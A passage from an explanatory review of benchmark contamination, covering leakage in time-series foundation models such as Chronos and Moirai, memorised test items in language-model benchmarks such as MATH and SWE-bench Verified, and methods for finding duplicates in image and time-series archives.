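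The M_DENSE result is also hard to interpret. On long forecasts, the original base and large models scored 0.22 and 0.21, while the new ones scored 0.26 and 0.45. The large model's gap is therefore big mostly because its new version did much worse than the new base model, which was trained on the same corpus. The original large model may have relied more on the leaked data, or one training run may have turned out badly. There is no way to tell with a single run per size, and the same doubt applies to the claim that larger models benefit more from leakage.

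The seriousness of the leak also depends on which data leaked. Aksu and colleagues describe the leaked data as the benchmark's training portions, meaning everything before the last 10% of each dataset. PatchTST, a network that the benchmark fits separately to each dataset, also uses that portion, and it scored 0.22 on the long M_DENSE forecasts, the same as the original base Moirai. So the original Moirai had no unfair advantage over PatchTST, but its score wasn't zero-shot. Meyer and colleagues describe the leak as exposure to the test data itself, which would be more serious.

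Comparisons between different models are weaker evidence. In one energy benchmark, Chronos had an error of 4.9% on Spanish electricity data that had been in its pretraining corpus, while the best model without pretraining had 8.1%. Leakage could explain the gap, but Chronos could also be the better forecaster.

### Correlated series from the same period

Indirect leakage requires only correlated series from the same period, as in the earlier example of electricity demand in two neighbouring cities. The largest measured effect comes from public transport in Madrid. Meyer and colleagues report that Rodrigo and Ortiz trained models in 2024 on bus, road and train series and tested them on the metro, which they had excluded from training. One model's training data ended when the metro test period began, while another's continued through it. The first model had a mean absolute error of 439, and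 the second had an error of 248, which is 43% lower.

That setting was close to ideal for leakage because nearly all the training series moved together with the metro. Meyer and colleagues also tested whether the effect would persist when the correlated series were a tiny part of the training data. They trained a small transformer from scratch on 484 series, mostly cash withdrawals and tourism figures, plus seven major stock indices, including the American Dow Jones. The stock data ended in December 2019 in one version and in December 2020 in the other. They trained each version ten times and used it to forecast another American index, the S&P 500, through the market crash of early 2020 and the rest of that year. In the second version, only about 1,600 of roughly 206,000 training values overlapped with this test period.

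Up to 1 May 2020, the mean absolute error was about 190 index points with the overlap and 217 without it, a reduction of about 12%. The version with the overlap did better in eight of the ten runs. For the rest of the year the averages were nearly equal, 108.7 and 108.3, which is consistent with the advantage coming from the shared crash, but the results with the overlap varied almost twice as much between runs in that period.

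The ten runs show that the difference up to May is probably not due to random variation in training. All ten concern the same event, so they cannot show how large the difference would be for another crisis or another index. Some of the 27-point gap could come from differences between the two versions other than the overlap. The researchers tuned the settings of the first version on stock data from the second half of 2019 and those of the second on data from the second half of 2020, which is inside the test year. The two versions' training data also started a year apart.

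Public archives have many overlaps of this kind. The Monash archive contains Melbourne weather records from 2010 to 2021, which cover the test period of its Melbourne pedestrian counts at the end of April 2020. Moirai, Time-MoE, Sundial and Toto all have both datasets in their pretraining collections. It is unknown whether this helped any of them, and the pandemic probably affected foot traffic more than rain did that month.

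GIFT-Eval's cleaned pretraining corpus also allows this kind of leakage, because a corpus can be free of direct leakage and still contain the weather of the test days. It includes a Monash dataset of Australian weather that runs from 1900 to 2021, according to Meyer and colleagues. The benchmark's Temperature Rain test set comes from Australian weather stations between 2015 and 2017. The three Moirai models trained on the cleaned corpus took the first three places on this test set, ahead of 18 other models. Their lead was small (0.345 to 0.350, against 0.356 for TimesFM in fourth place), and they may just have learned how Australian weather behaves.

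Meyer and colleagues also count it as indirect leakage when a model trains on a series at one sampling rate and is tested on the same series at another, as with hourly and ten-minute solar power. Developers disagree about this, and some treat different sampling rates as practically independent datasets, though hourly averages contain most of the information in daily ones.

### Rain gauges in the Chronos training data

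Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, tested a released model, Chronos, on daily rainfall data known to be in its training files, which none of the experiments above did. The Chronos training data include records from one group of American rain gauges, the US Historical Climatology Network, but other gauges in the same national archive are not listed there. If training on a gauge's record helps Chronos forecast it, Chronos should do better on the listed gauges than on their neighbours.

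The researchers took 300 stretches of 576 days from each group, all from 2010 to 2014. Chronos receives the first 512 days of each stretch and forecasts the last 64. To confirm that the first group was in the training data, they converted the units and compared the records with the released files day by day. They found 299 exact matches and dropped the other stretch, which had a day missing. For the second group, they relied on the list of datasets in the corpus. Half of these gauges stood within 39 km of a gauge in the corpus.

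#### Choosing a score that depends on the model

The usual forecasting scores were useless here. About 73% of the days had no rain, so Chronos's median forecast is zero nearly everywhere. A rule that always predicts zero has a mean absolute scaled error of 0.6398, the same as one of the Chronos models. Making the model at least ten times larger left this score exactly the same on at least 97% of the stretches.

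Yang and colleagues therefore used the loss Chronos was trained on. Chronos turns each value into one of a fixed set of symbols and gives every possible next symbol a probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability Chronos gave the true symbol, summed over the 64 days and an end marker. A model that had memorised the record would give the true values high probabilities and have a low loss.

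#### Adjusting for difficulty

Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges it had trained on. For the version with 46 million parameters, the average loss was 139.7 on these and 134.7 on the others. Part of the reason is that the first group was harder. As a measure of difficulty that involves no model, the researchers used

$$d = \frac{\text{average daily rainfall in the 64 forecast days}}{\text{average day-to-day change in the 512 earlier days}}$$

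This was 5.2% higher for the gauges in the corpus. They then fitted the equation

$$L = \alpha + \beta D + \gamma d + \varepsilon$$

where $L$ is the loss, $D$ is 1 for a gauge in the corpus and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is the part that the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient $\beta$ is the difference in loss between gauges of equal difficulty. If training on a gauge had helped, it would be negative. The estimate was +3.15, with a 95% interval from −6.46 to 12.89.

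The lower end of the interval is the largest advantage compatible with the data. As a share of the average loss on the other gauges, it is $6.46 / 134.65 = 4.8\%$. For the four sizes of Chronos, this limit ranged from 4.8% to 5.2%. Neighbouring gauges record the same storms, so they are not fully independent evidence. Grouping the gauges into squares of two degrees of latitude and longitude raised the limits to between 5.2% and 5.7%. Larger versions showed no sign of gaining more. An advantage of 4.8% would mean that Chronos gave the true values about 10% more probability on average.

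The adjustment could miss some other difference between the two groups of gauges. To check, Yang and colleagues ran the same comparison on five models from three other families (Moirai, TimesFM and Lag-Llama) whose published corpora do not list either group. All five also did worse on the first group, by amounts similar to Chronos's. The difference between Chronos and these models gave a separate limit of 5.8%. This limit does not use $d$, but it assumes that the same gauges are hard for all the models, and for the same reasons.

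#### What the limit covers

The limit does not prove that the effect is zero, because a study of this size could reliably detect only a true advantage of about 11.5% or more. The limit is near 5% because the estimate fell on the other side of zero.

More importantly, leakage affected the second group of gauges too. Neighbouring gauges in the corpus had recorded the same storms, and the corpus also contained a worldwide reconstruction of the weather on those days. The typical gauge outside the corpus had a correlation of 0.63 with its best match among the five nearest gauges inside it. The study therefore measured what a gauge's own record adds when the model has already trained on similar records from nearby. It did not measure how much those similar records helped, so it does not contradict the Madrid result, which was entirely about similar records.

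It also doesn't contradict the Moirai result. Seattle traffic has daily and weekly patterns that a model can learn from the training portion and use in the test period without memorising any particular day. Rainfall has much weaker patterns of this kind, and anything Chronos learned about American rainfall in general would help with both groups of gauges and so cancel out in a comparison between them.

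The authors also note that they chose the loss as their main score after seeing the usual scores fail, and that they could verify membership for only one model family and one kind of data. They also looked at the UCI electricity data but could not reproduce the Chronos corpus version from the original files.

### How many copies a model needs before it remembers

To find out why the effect on Chronos was so small, Yang and colleagues created leakage deliberately. They took released models and continued training them on 8,000 stretches of rainfall, to which they added copies of 180 others. Each of the 180 appeared between 1 and 32 times in one of three forms:

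- exact copies;
- near-duplicates, with a correlation of 0.99 to the original;
- blends of the original with a randomly chosen stretch, similar to the mixtures that the makers of Chronos add to its training data.

The models were trained on this collection for ten passes, so each planted item came up between 10 and 320 times. Another 400 stretches were left out of the collection. Training somewhat improves a model's forecasts of all rainfall, so a planted stretch counted as memorised only if its forecast improved more than those of 95% of the 400 left out. A form was detectable at a given dose if at least four of its ten stretches counted as memorised, or if their average improvement was significantly larger than that of the 400.

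| Model | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 46 million parameters | 20 exposures | Never | Never |
| Chronos, 709 million | 20 | Never | Never |
| TimesFM 1.0 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| TimesFM 2.0 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | Never | Only at 10 |
| Moirai, small | Never | Never | Never |

The lowest dose in this experiment was ten exposures. In a second run that scored the stretches after every pass, the larger Chronos first showed signs of memory after 8 exposures and TimesFM 1.0 after 9. After a single exposure, one of ten stretches stood out for Chronos and none for TimesFM, but with so few stretches the true share could be as high as 45% for Chronos and 31% for TimesFM. The Lag-Llama result for blends is probably a fluke, since it didn't recur at higher doses.

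The null result for the small Moirai agrees with the GIFT-Eval experiment, where that model was the one that gained little from leakage. The large Moirai, which gained the most in that experiment, is missing from the planted experiment because its training was unstable at every setting the researchers tried.

Chronos's original training used far less of the rain gauge data than this. Yang and colleagues estimate from the published description of the process that each day of a gauge's record appeared about once unmixed and about six times in blends. The chance that the training included a particular 576-day stretch exactly as it appears in the test was about 1 in 550. An effect too small to detect is roughly what one would expect from so little exposure.

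Their thresholds are probably too low for ordinary pretraining. The planted items made up 19% of the collection, and they were the last thing the models learned, whereas a series seen early in pretraining can fade as training continues. But the margin differs between models. The training schedule of TimesFM implies several passes over its data, and it was also the only family to show clear signs of learning from both near-duplicates and blends. A developer who concluded from the Chronos result that TimesFM is safe would be extrapolating in the wrong direction. (In language models, as the authors point out, a single copy of a test set in the training data can already have a measurable effect.)

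The experiment also tested methods for detecting leakage. Four scores based on the loss did no better than guessing at identifying which rain gauges were in the Chronos corpus. The same scores separated planted copies from unseen stretches almost perfectly after 320 exposures, so they can detect leakage when it is substantial.

### Testing only on data recorded after training

Meyer and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably police what goes into pretraining corpora, so benchmark designers should guarantee that training and test data are separate. Under their proposal, developers may train on anything, but every test value must be more recent than the latest training data of any model in the comparison. If the latest training data are from June, all the models are tested on data from July onwards. This rules out both direct and indirect leakage, because none of the models' corpora could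 contain data from July or later. The only thing benchmark designers need to know about a model's training data is the date at which they end.

Such a benchmark takes a lot of work to maintain. Each time someone adds a newer model, the test period has to move and the older models have to be run again, since scores from different periods are not comparable. Collecting new test data also takes a long time for slowly updated series. GIFT-Eval includes 48,000 monthly series with forecasts 18 months ahead, so a fresh test set of that kind would take a year and a half to collect. By then, most of the models being tested would be out of date.

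Yang and colleagues raise a different objection, that newer data may be easier or harder to forecast for reasons unrelated to leakage. They had a third group of 1,055 stretches from June 2024 onwards, after the release of the Chronos models they tested. These came from the same pool of gauges as their group from outside the corpus, but the average loss of the 46-million-parameter Chronos was 10.2 lower on them. That is about twice the difference they were trying to measure, and even a simple statistic of the raw rainfall could partly distinguish the two periods. A comparison of the leaked gauges with the new data would have suggested that training on a gauge makes forecasts of it worse. If the weather had changed in the other direction, the same comparison would have produced convincing but false evidence of leakage.

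This is a good argument against estimating leakage from one model's scores on old and new data. It matters much less for ranking models, which is Meyer and colleagues' main aim. If every model forecasts the same July, an unusually easy July helps them all. It could still favour some models over others, and one period is a small sample of what can happen. Thousands of series from the same three months share the same heatwave or market slump, so they provide fewer independent trials than their number suggests. Repeating the test over several periods would help more than adding series.

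A model whose training data end later will also have seen more recent patterns. That is a real advantage and should count when someone is choosing a model to use, but it makes it harder to tell which architecture is better.

Some benchmarks have started to use fresher data and stricter rules. The M6 forecasting competition scored entrants on asset prices that did not yet exist when they submitted their forecasts. Meyer and colleagues mention two newer projects, TempusBench and Fidel-TS. TempusBench has 48 forecasting tasks from sources outside any known pretraining corpus, and its makers propose to add live tests. Fidel-TS collects its data through live interfaces with restricted access. Li and colleagues describe TIME, a 2026 benchmark, as part of the same shift.

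A dataset that no developer has used yet is safe from direct leakage until somebody trains a model on it. But it is exposed to indirect leakage from the start if other training data cover the same period. Only a live test, or one that keeps moving its dates forward, avoids both kinds of leakage.

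## Benchmark text in the training data of language models

Developers train language models to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, which contains many of the benchmarks later used to test these models. A score can therefore reflect direct leakage, as with forecasting models pretrained on public archives. But a leaked question may be one passage among billions, so it is unclear whether it raises the score.

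### How benchmark items get into the training text

Many benchmarks are public files, and people repost them in code repositories and tutorials, where web crawlers pick them up. Sometimes the answers were online before the benchmark existed, as with coding benchmarks made from bugs that programmers had already fixed in public projects. Translated copies of a benchmark can leak too. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which further training on translated benchmarks raised a model's scores on the English originals.

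Developers usually search for leaked items by matching sequences of text. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 looked for runs of 13 words that also occurred in a benchmark, and its filter for GPT-4 looked for 50 matching characters. Such filters miss reworded items. For example, one task in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The training data of Olmo 3, an open model, include a function that does this with different variable names and a different method, so the two have no long sequence in common.

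Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining text and all of its later training data for duplicates of benchmark problems. They counted a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the benchmark problem. Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. A language model judged the pairs and wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates in a hand-labelled sample. With hundreds of candidates per problem, some of the 75.9% could be false alarms, although a second model rechecked the flagged pairs. The search also covered too little of the pretraining text to find every duplicate.

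No single published filter tested removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. Together, the filters removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. Verbatim copies also got through. One of Olmo 3's later training sets contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark on which Olmo 3's developers reported results. The developers have since fixed the error.

### Models trained on known numbers of copies

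Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect of copies directly by training models from scratch on web text mixed with copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters, and the number of copies ranged from 0 to 3,162. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter regardless of the number of copies, so the copies replaced other text. One copy made up about 0.2% of the smallest model's training text and 0.02% of the largest model's.

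A single copy barely changed the share of problems the models solved. Accuracy stayed near that of the clean models, which was close to zero, up to about 10 copies, and then rose steeply at around 100. But one copy was enough to change the loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the reference solutions. For each dose, the researchers fitted the curve

$$L = E + C_0\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the computing power used in training and $E$ is the floor that the loss approaches as $C$ grows. The estimated floor for clean text was 3.594. Almost all the models trained with even one copy had a lower loss than that. Taken literally, one copy was worth more than unlimited computing power, but the floor is an extrapolation from five small models and may be wrong for much larger ones.

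The gain in accuracy came from memorised solutions. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, accuracy fell to 0.04% or less, even for models trained on 316 copies.

Longer solutions are harder to recite. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it has a 37% chance of producing a 100-token solution exactly, but only a 2% chance for 400 tokens. In practice, the later tokens of a memorised solution are usually easier to predict than the first ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the negative log-probability of token $t$ roughly follows $e + A\,t^{-\beta}$. If $e$ is above zero, the chance of completing a solution shrinks exponentially with its length. If $e$ is practically zero and $\beta$ is greater than 1, the sum of these terms stays finite, so the model can recite solutions of any length with about the same chance.

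These probabilities matter most when the model samples tokens in proportion to them (a temperature of 1) instead of always choosing the most likely token (a temperature of 0). For the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on 400-token solutions.

Multiple-choice tests need far fewer copies, because the model only has to assign the right option a slightly higher probability than the others. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) mixed questions from seven such benchmarks into the training text of models that also had 20 training tokens per parameter. The table gives the models' accuracy by the number of copies of each question.

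| Parameters | No copies | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies of the benchmark text in the training data added 6 points to the smallest model's score and almost 16 to the scores of the two largest. Bordt and colleagues estimate that a single copy could add as many as 3 points.

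### How later training dilutes the effect

Most current models train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and the extra text weakens the effect of a fixed number of benchmark copies. In Bordt and colleagues' smallest model, 12 copies raised accuracy by 18 points when the model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, but had no measurable effect at 300 tokens per parameter.

The timing of the copies also matters. In another run, the researchers put all the copies early in training and then continued with new text. After five times the usual amount of new text, even 144 copies no longer made a difference. When they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, part of the effect on the loss remained. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also reports that the effect of copies grows with repetition and fades with later training.

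The gain from training on benchmark text also fades in larger models as training continues. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and trained it on four copies of several benchmarks. Its accuracy rose by 17 points on average. They then trained it on ordinary text for 13% of the remaining training, and the gain shrank by 87%, to about 2 points.

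One cause of this forgetting is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every training step. By step $t_2$, the direct contribution of step $t_1$ has shrunk by the factor

$$\prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2} (1 - \gamma_i \lambda)$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$ and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. In the experiments, models forgot even faster than this. Bordt and colleagues therefore estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10%. They could not test this on Llama.

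None of this helps much when benchmark text leaks in near the end of training. The ZebraLogic puzzles were in the data for one of the last stages of Olmo 3's training, so little new text came after them to weaken their effect.

Legitimate training can weaken a model's memorisation of test answers. Schaeffer and colleagues trained their models further on MATH's training set, which is separate from the test set. This lowered the test loss of models that had trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set and raised it for those that had trained on more. A worse result after such training can therefore mean that the model has lost memorised answers rather than become worse at mathematics.

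### Gains on questions that did not leak

Bordt and colleagues measured the effect of leakage by comparing accuracy on leaked questions with accuracy on others from the same benchmarks. This works only if training on the leaked questions does not improve accuracy on the others. Spiesberger and colleagues found a case where it did when they trained Olmo 3 on half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories, with worked answers from a stronger model. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on that half and to 87.3% on the other. Comparing the two halves would have put the effect at 0.6 points, although the training had raised accuracy by more than 20 points.

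This does not always happen. In the same experiment on MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy from 46.4% to 63.0% on the leaked half but only to 48.8% on the other.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a contamination rate they considered realistic, four reworded versions of each leaked question per 10,000 training examples. After ten passes over the data, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 10 to 11 points higher on the MuSR questions that had not leaked than the same models trained without the reworded versions. The rate came from their search for duplicates of MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, which are much more common online than MuSR's long stories. They found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched, so the gain is not an estimate of how much published MuSR scores are inflated.

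It is also debatable whether a gain on new questions should count as inflation, because a model that has become better at story problems in general has learned something useful. Accuracy on a related benchmark of detective stories did not improve, which suggests the gain was narrow, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that benchmark. Training on reworded MBPP items also raised accuracy on another coding benchmark, HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

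### Comparisons with new tests

Outsiders can rarely retrain a commercial model without the leaked text, but they can test it on new questions. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems in the style of the popular school arithmetic benchmark GSM8k. Models from early and mid-2024 scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. As with copied images, leakage cannot add much to the score of a model that would get nearly everything right without it.

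Scores can also fall because a new test is harder, as probably happened with the new ImageNet pictures, so Zhang and colleagues checked the difficulty in several ways. People given 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could solved an average of 4.07 from the old set and 4.36 from the new one. Two models older than GSM8k did about equally well on both sets, although models that old probably solve very few problems in either. If anything, the new set seems slightly easier, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain the drops.

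*MathArena* (2025) compares scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school mathematics contest, and uses human results to allow for differences in difficulty. Many models scored 10% to 20% higher on the 2024 contest than expected, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40% higher. Even the 2025 contest had eight problems that were already online in a similar form.

Changing only the names in a question is another way to keep the difficulty nearly constant. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) reports such a test on ProntoQA, a set of logic problems. Falcon3 10B did significantly worse with unfamiliar names, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not, and its accuracy with the plainest prompt rose from 89.7% to 99.3%.

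In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared recent models' results on 89 coding tasks with their results on versions whose requirements or starting code had changed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The original tasks come from DeepSWE, whose tasks were written from scratch to limit contamination, according to Epoch AI. Qin and colleagues see the drops as a sign that models are fitted to familiar benchmarks. But the changes may simply have made the tasks harder, and the paper reports no human solve rates that would help check this. The two models' drops differ by only 2.5 points, which is too little on 89 tasks to show that one gained more from familiarity than the other.

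They have more direct evidence for some base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns them into assistants. When they let ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continue writing after it had answered a test question, it often wrote out the next questions in the test set, with their answers. It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval and 80.1% of GSM8K word for word. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

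Marking every reproduced item wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6% and moved it from first to last of four models. The 16.6-point drop is an upper limit on how much the detected copies directly inflated its score, because ERNIE would surely have solved some of those items without having memorised them. Undetected copies, and any help the copies gave with other questions, would add to this.

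A test created after a model's training data ends can still contain text from that data. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 580 code repositories created after the reported end of three models' training data. Depending on the model, 68 to 82 of them showed signs of memorisation at the 5% significance level, compared with about 29 expected by chance. The excess is probably due to programmers reusing old code in new projects.

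### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. The 500 tasks come from 12 public Python projects. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on this benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and memorised solutions as the reasons.

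OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). In one task, the tests import a function by a name that does not appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about every task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the bug report for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix when given only a task's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated a programmer's comment verbatim from the changed code.

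Memorised solutions raise scores, partly by helping models pass faulty tests that would otherwise lower them. For example, a model that has memorised the original fix can pass a test that requires an unstated name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the bug report did not explicitly ask for, and the software version that had introduced it.

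OpenAI did not estimate how much memorisation raised scores. If memorisation accounted for all 31 of those tasks and no others, it would have added 6.2 points. This estimate is rough, since GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the required names, and memorised fixes may have helped with ordinary tasks. For comparison, the best published score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

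Memorisation of these tasks seems to be common. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports that every model tested showed some task-specific memory on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled lines of the fix or details of the tests on more than 18%. The weaker signs of memorisation are less convincing, because models can guess a good deal about a well-organised project. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench, but also up to 53% of the time for projects outside the benchmark.

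OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because the same questioning had turned up fewer memorised details there and no complete fix. It later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a cleaned version, made by repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks. The new version stops models from looking up answers during the test, but it cannot undo memorisation in training.

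SWE-Bench Pro has public tasks and tasks from private company code, which models are unlikely to have trained on. In Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* results, GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public tasks and 14.9% of the private ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 17.8%. Leakage of the public code could explain part of these gaps, but Scale AI describes the private tasks as harder.

### Memorised tables from the older archives

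Web text also contains the datasets in older archives. One of the best known is Adult, a table of American census data from the UCI repository, used to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) describes a test of whether a language model has memorised such a table. The researchers give the model the column names and the first rows, stop in the middle of a row and ask it to continue.

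Given text from the Adult dataset that broke off mid-word, the model completed the word, finished the row and continued with the next rows in the file. Each row includes a statistical weight, such as 234721, that nobody could work out from the person's age or job, so the model must have memorised these rows.

If a language model has memorised a whole table, labels included, a new random split of that table is not an independent test set for it. But a model that reproduces the first rows may not have memorised the rest, since tutorials usually print the top of a file. It also may not use what it has memorised when predicting a person's income. In the MATH experiments, a few copies in the training data made the test solutions much more probable but did not help the models solve the problems. A table that has never been online would provide a fairer test of a language model on tabular data.

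## Finding duplicates and repairing archives

A simple program can find cases that match in every stored value. Finding other duplicates requires deciding how alike two cases must be to count as copies, and that decision causes most of the difficulty in cleaning an archive.

### The search, step by step

The search should start with the inputs the model receives. If a program crops every photograph to its centre and shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels, two pictures that differ only at the edges become the same input, and comparing the original files would not reveal the match. (The Android apps with different file hashes but identical byteplots were an example.) But processing may also remove a date or serial number that would have shown that two cases come from the same recording.

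Hashing each processed case finds exact copies. It is fast even for millions of cases, and a false match is very unlikely with a good hash. But it misses copies that differ even slightly. Rounding the values first helps only partly, because nearly equal values can still round differently. For example, to three decimal places, 0.12349 becomes 0.123 and 0.12351 becomes 0.124.

Near-copies require a measure of similarity. A perceptual hash is a short code designed so that similar pictures get similar codes. It usually survives resizing but often fails after cropping or rotation. The alternative, as in the CIFAR search, is to compare *features*, the lists of numbers that a neural network produces. The usual measure for two lists $q$ and $c$ is their cosine similarity:

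$$s(q,c) = \frac{q \cdot c}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert c \rVert}$$

Two lists of features that point in the same direction have a cosine similarity of 1. Features tolerate more kinds of change, but two different photographs of similar frogs may also have similar features.

The next step is to set a threshold above which a pair counts as a match. Unrelated pairs vastly outnumber copies, so even a tiny error rate can produce many false matches. CIFAR-10 has 500 million pairs of a test image and a training image. A rule that wrongly matched one pair in a million would produce 500 false matches, more than the 286 test images for which Barz and Denzler found a real copy in the training set. Because they expected many false matches from any threshold, they had a person look through the pairs.

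Their search compared each test image only with its closest training image, so it would miss a copy if a merely similar image was closer. *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022) suggests this as a possible reason why many near-duplicates remained in ciFAIR-10. For the other new CIFAR-10 test set, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* inspected the ten nearest neighbours instead.

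Matching pairs of images must be combined into groups before the data is split. If A matches B and B matches C, the usual method puts all three in one group, even if the similarity between A and C is below the threshold. *A Data-Centric Perspective on the Influence of Image Data Quality* (2025) describes a clean-up that keeps one image from each group. But this method of grouping joins two groups after a single false match, and a long chain of slightly different images can connect images that have nothing in common.

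Finally, each group goes entirely on one side of the split. This keeps matched cases from ending up on both sides, but related cases that the search missed still can.

### Extra steps for time series

Copies of a time series can differ in nearly every stored value. The easiest difference to undo is one of units or offset. If a program rescales two series of length $n$ to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the distance between them depends only on their correlation $r$:

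$$\lVert x - y \rVert^2 = 2n(1 - r)$$

A copy in other units then has a distance of zero, apart from rounding. Yang and colleagues' rain gauge records differed in this way, with one archive using tenths of a millimetre and the other hundredths of an inch. A copy with its sign reversed, which can happen when someone swaps two electrodes, has a correlation of −1, so the program should also check for strong negative correlations.

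If one series starts a few steps later than the other, a point-by-point comparison can give a low correlation even though most of the values agree. The program can slide one series along the other and keep the highest correlation, but sliding also makes unrelated series more likely to appear similar, especially if both have a daily cycle. If the series have different time steps, the program has to average the finer one to the coarser step before comparing them.

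Overlapping windows are easy to miss. Suppose a long recording is cut into windows of 100 values, with a new window starting every 10 values. A window from the middle then shares at least 10 values with 18 others. If a random split puts half of the windows in the training set, the chance that it includes none of those 18 is about 1 in 260,000. Yet no two windows are identical, so hashing whole windows finds nothing. Hashing every run of 10 values would find the overlap, unless the curators rescaled each window separately, in which case the program has to rescale each run before comparing it.

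File names don't reliably reveal duplicates, as with the electricity datasets that had several names, so the search has to compare contents across all the files. Simple series can match by coincidence, as in ElectricDevices, so a match between them is weaker evidence of duplication. Comparing values also cannot show that two different heartbeats come from the same patient.

### Leakage in seven visual datasets

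The 2025 study by Ramos and colleagues shows how much the results of a duplicate search depend on the threshold. It covers 20 splits of seven image datasets, from a test set of about 3,000 images to LAION, which has about 407 million captioned web images used for pretraining.

They first needed features that would still match a picture after common alterations. They took 5,000 of the 31,783 photographs in Flickr30k, altered them by flipping, rotating, cropping, blurring, shrinking or recolouring, and tried to find each original in the full set. CLIP features worked well for crops, horizontal flips and resizing. Features from DINOv2, another image network, worked best for colour changes but less well for crops and geometric changes, which are more common in copied pictures. They chose CLIP, partly because LAION's makers had already published CLIP features for the whole collection.

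The researchers counted a pair as identical at a similarity of 0.98 or more and as near-identical from 0.95 to 0.98. At both thresholds, the search caught every unaltered copy, but it caught only 8% of the altered copies at 0.98 and 16% at 0.95. Altered copies nearly always scored higher than unrelated pairs, but most scored below 0.95, so the features were not the main problem. They accepted these misses to avoid false matches, so they describe their leakage rates as conservative.

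Dividing a leakage rate by 0.16 would not give a sound estimate of the true rate, because the 16% is an average over alterations that include inverted colours and 45-degree rotations. Real copies on the web are more often just resized or cropped.

The false match rate in the Flickr30k test was at most 2.08 per 10 million pairs, or about 33 false matches among 159 million pairs. At that rate, comparing ImageNet's validation and training sets, which form 64 billion pairs, would give about 13,000 false matches. The search found only about 1,700 validation images with any match, so the rate was clearly lower for ImageNet, but it may not have been negligible. Ramos and colleagues also note that the near-identical pairs often show the same person or object in different poses, rather than copies of one image.

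All five datasets with separate training and test images had some leakage between the two sets. In ImageNet, 1.58% of the validation images had an identical picture in the training set and another 1.78% had a near-identical one. OpenImages had 0.05% identical pictures but about 1.4% near-identical ones, and TextCaps had no identical pictures and 0.69% near-identical ones. The 2017 validation set of COCO, a standard object-detection dataset, had 3% near-identical pictures.

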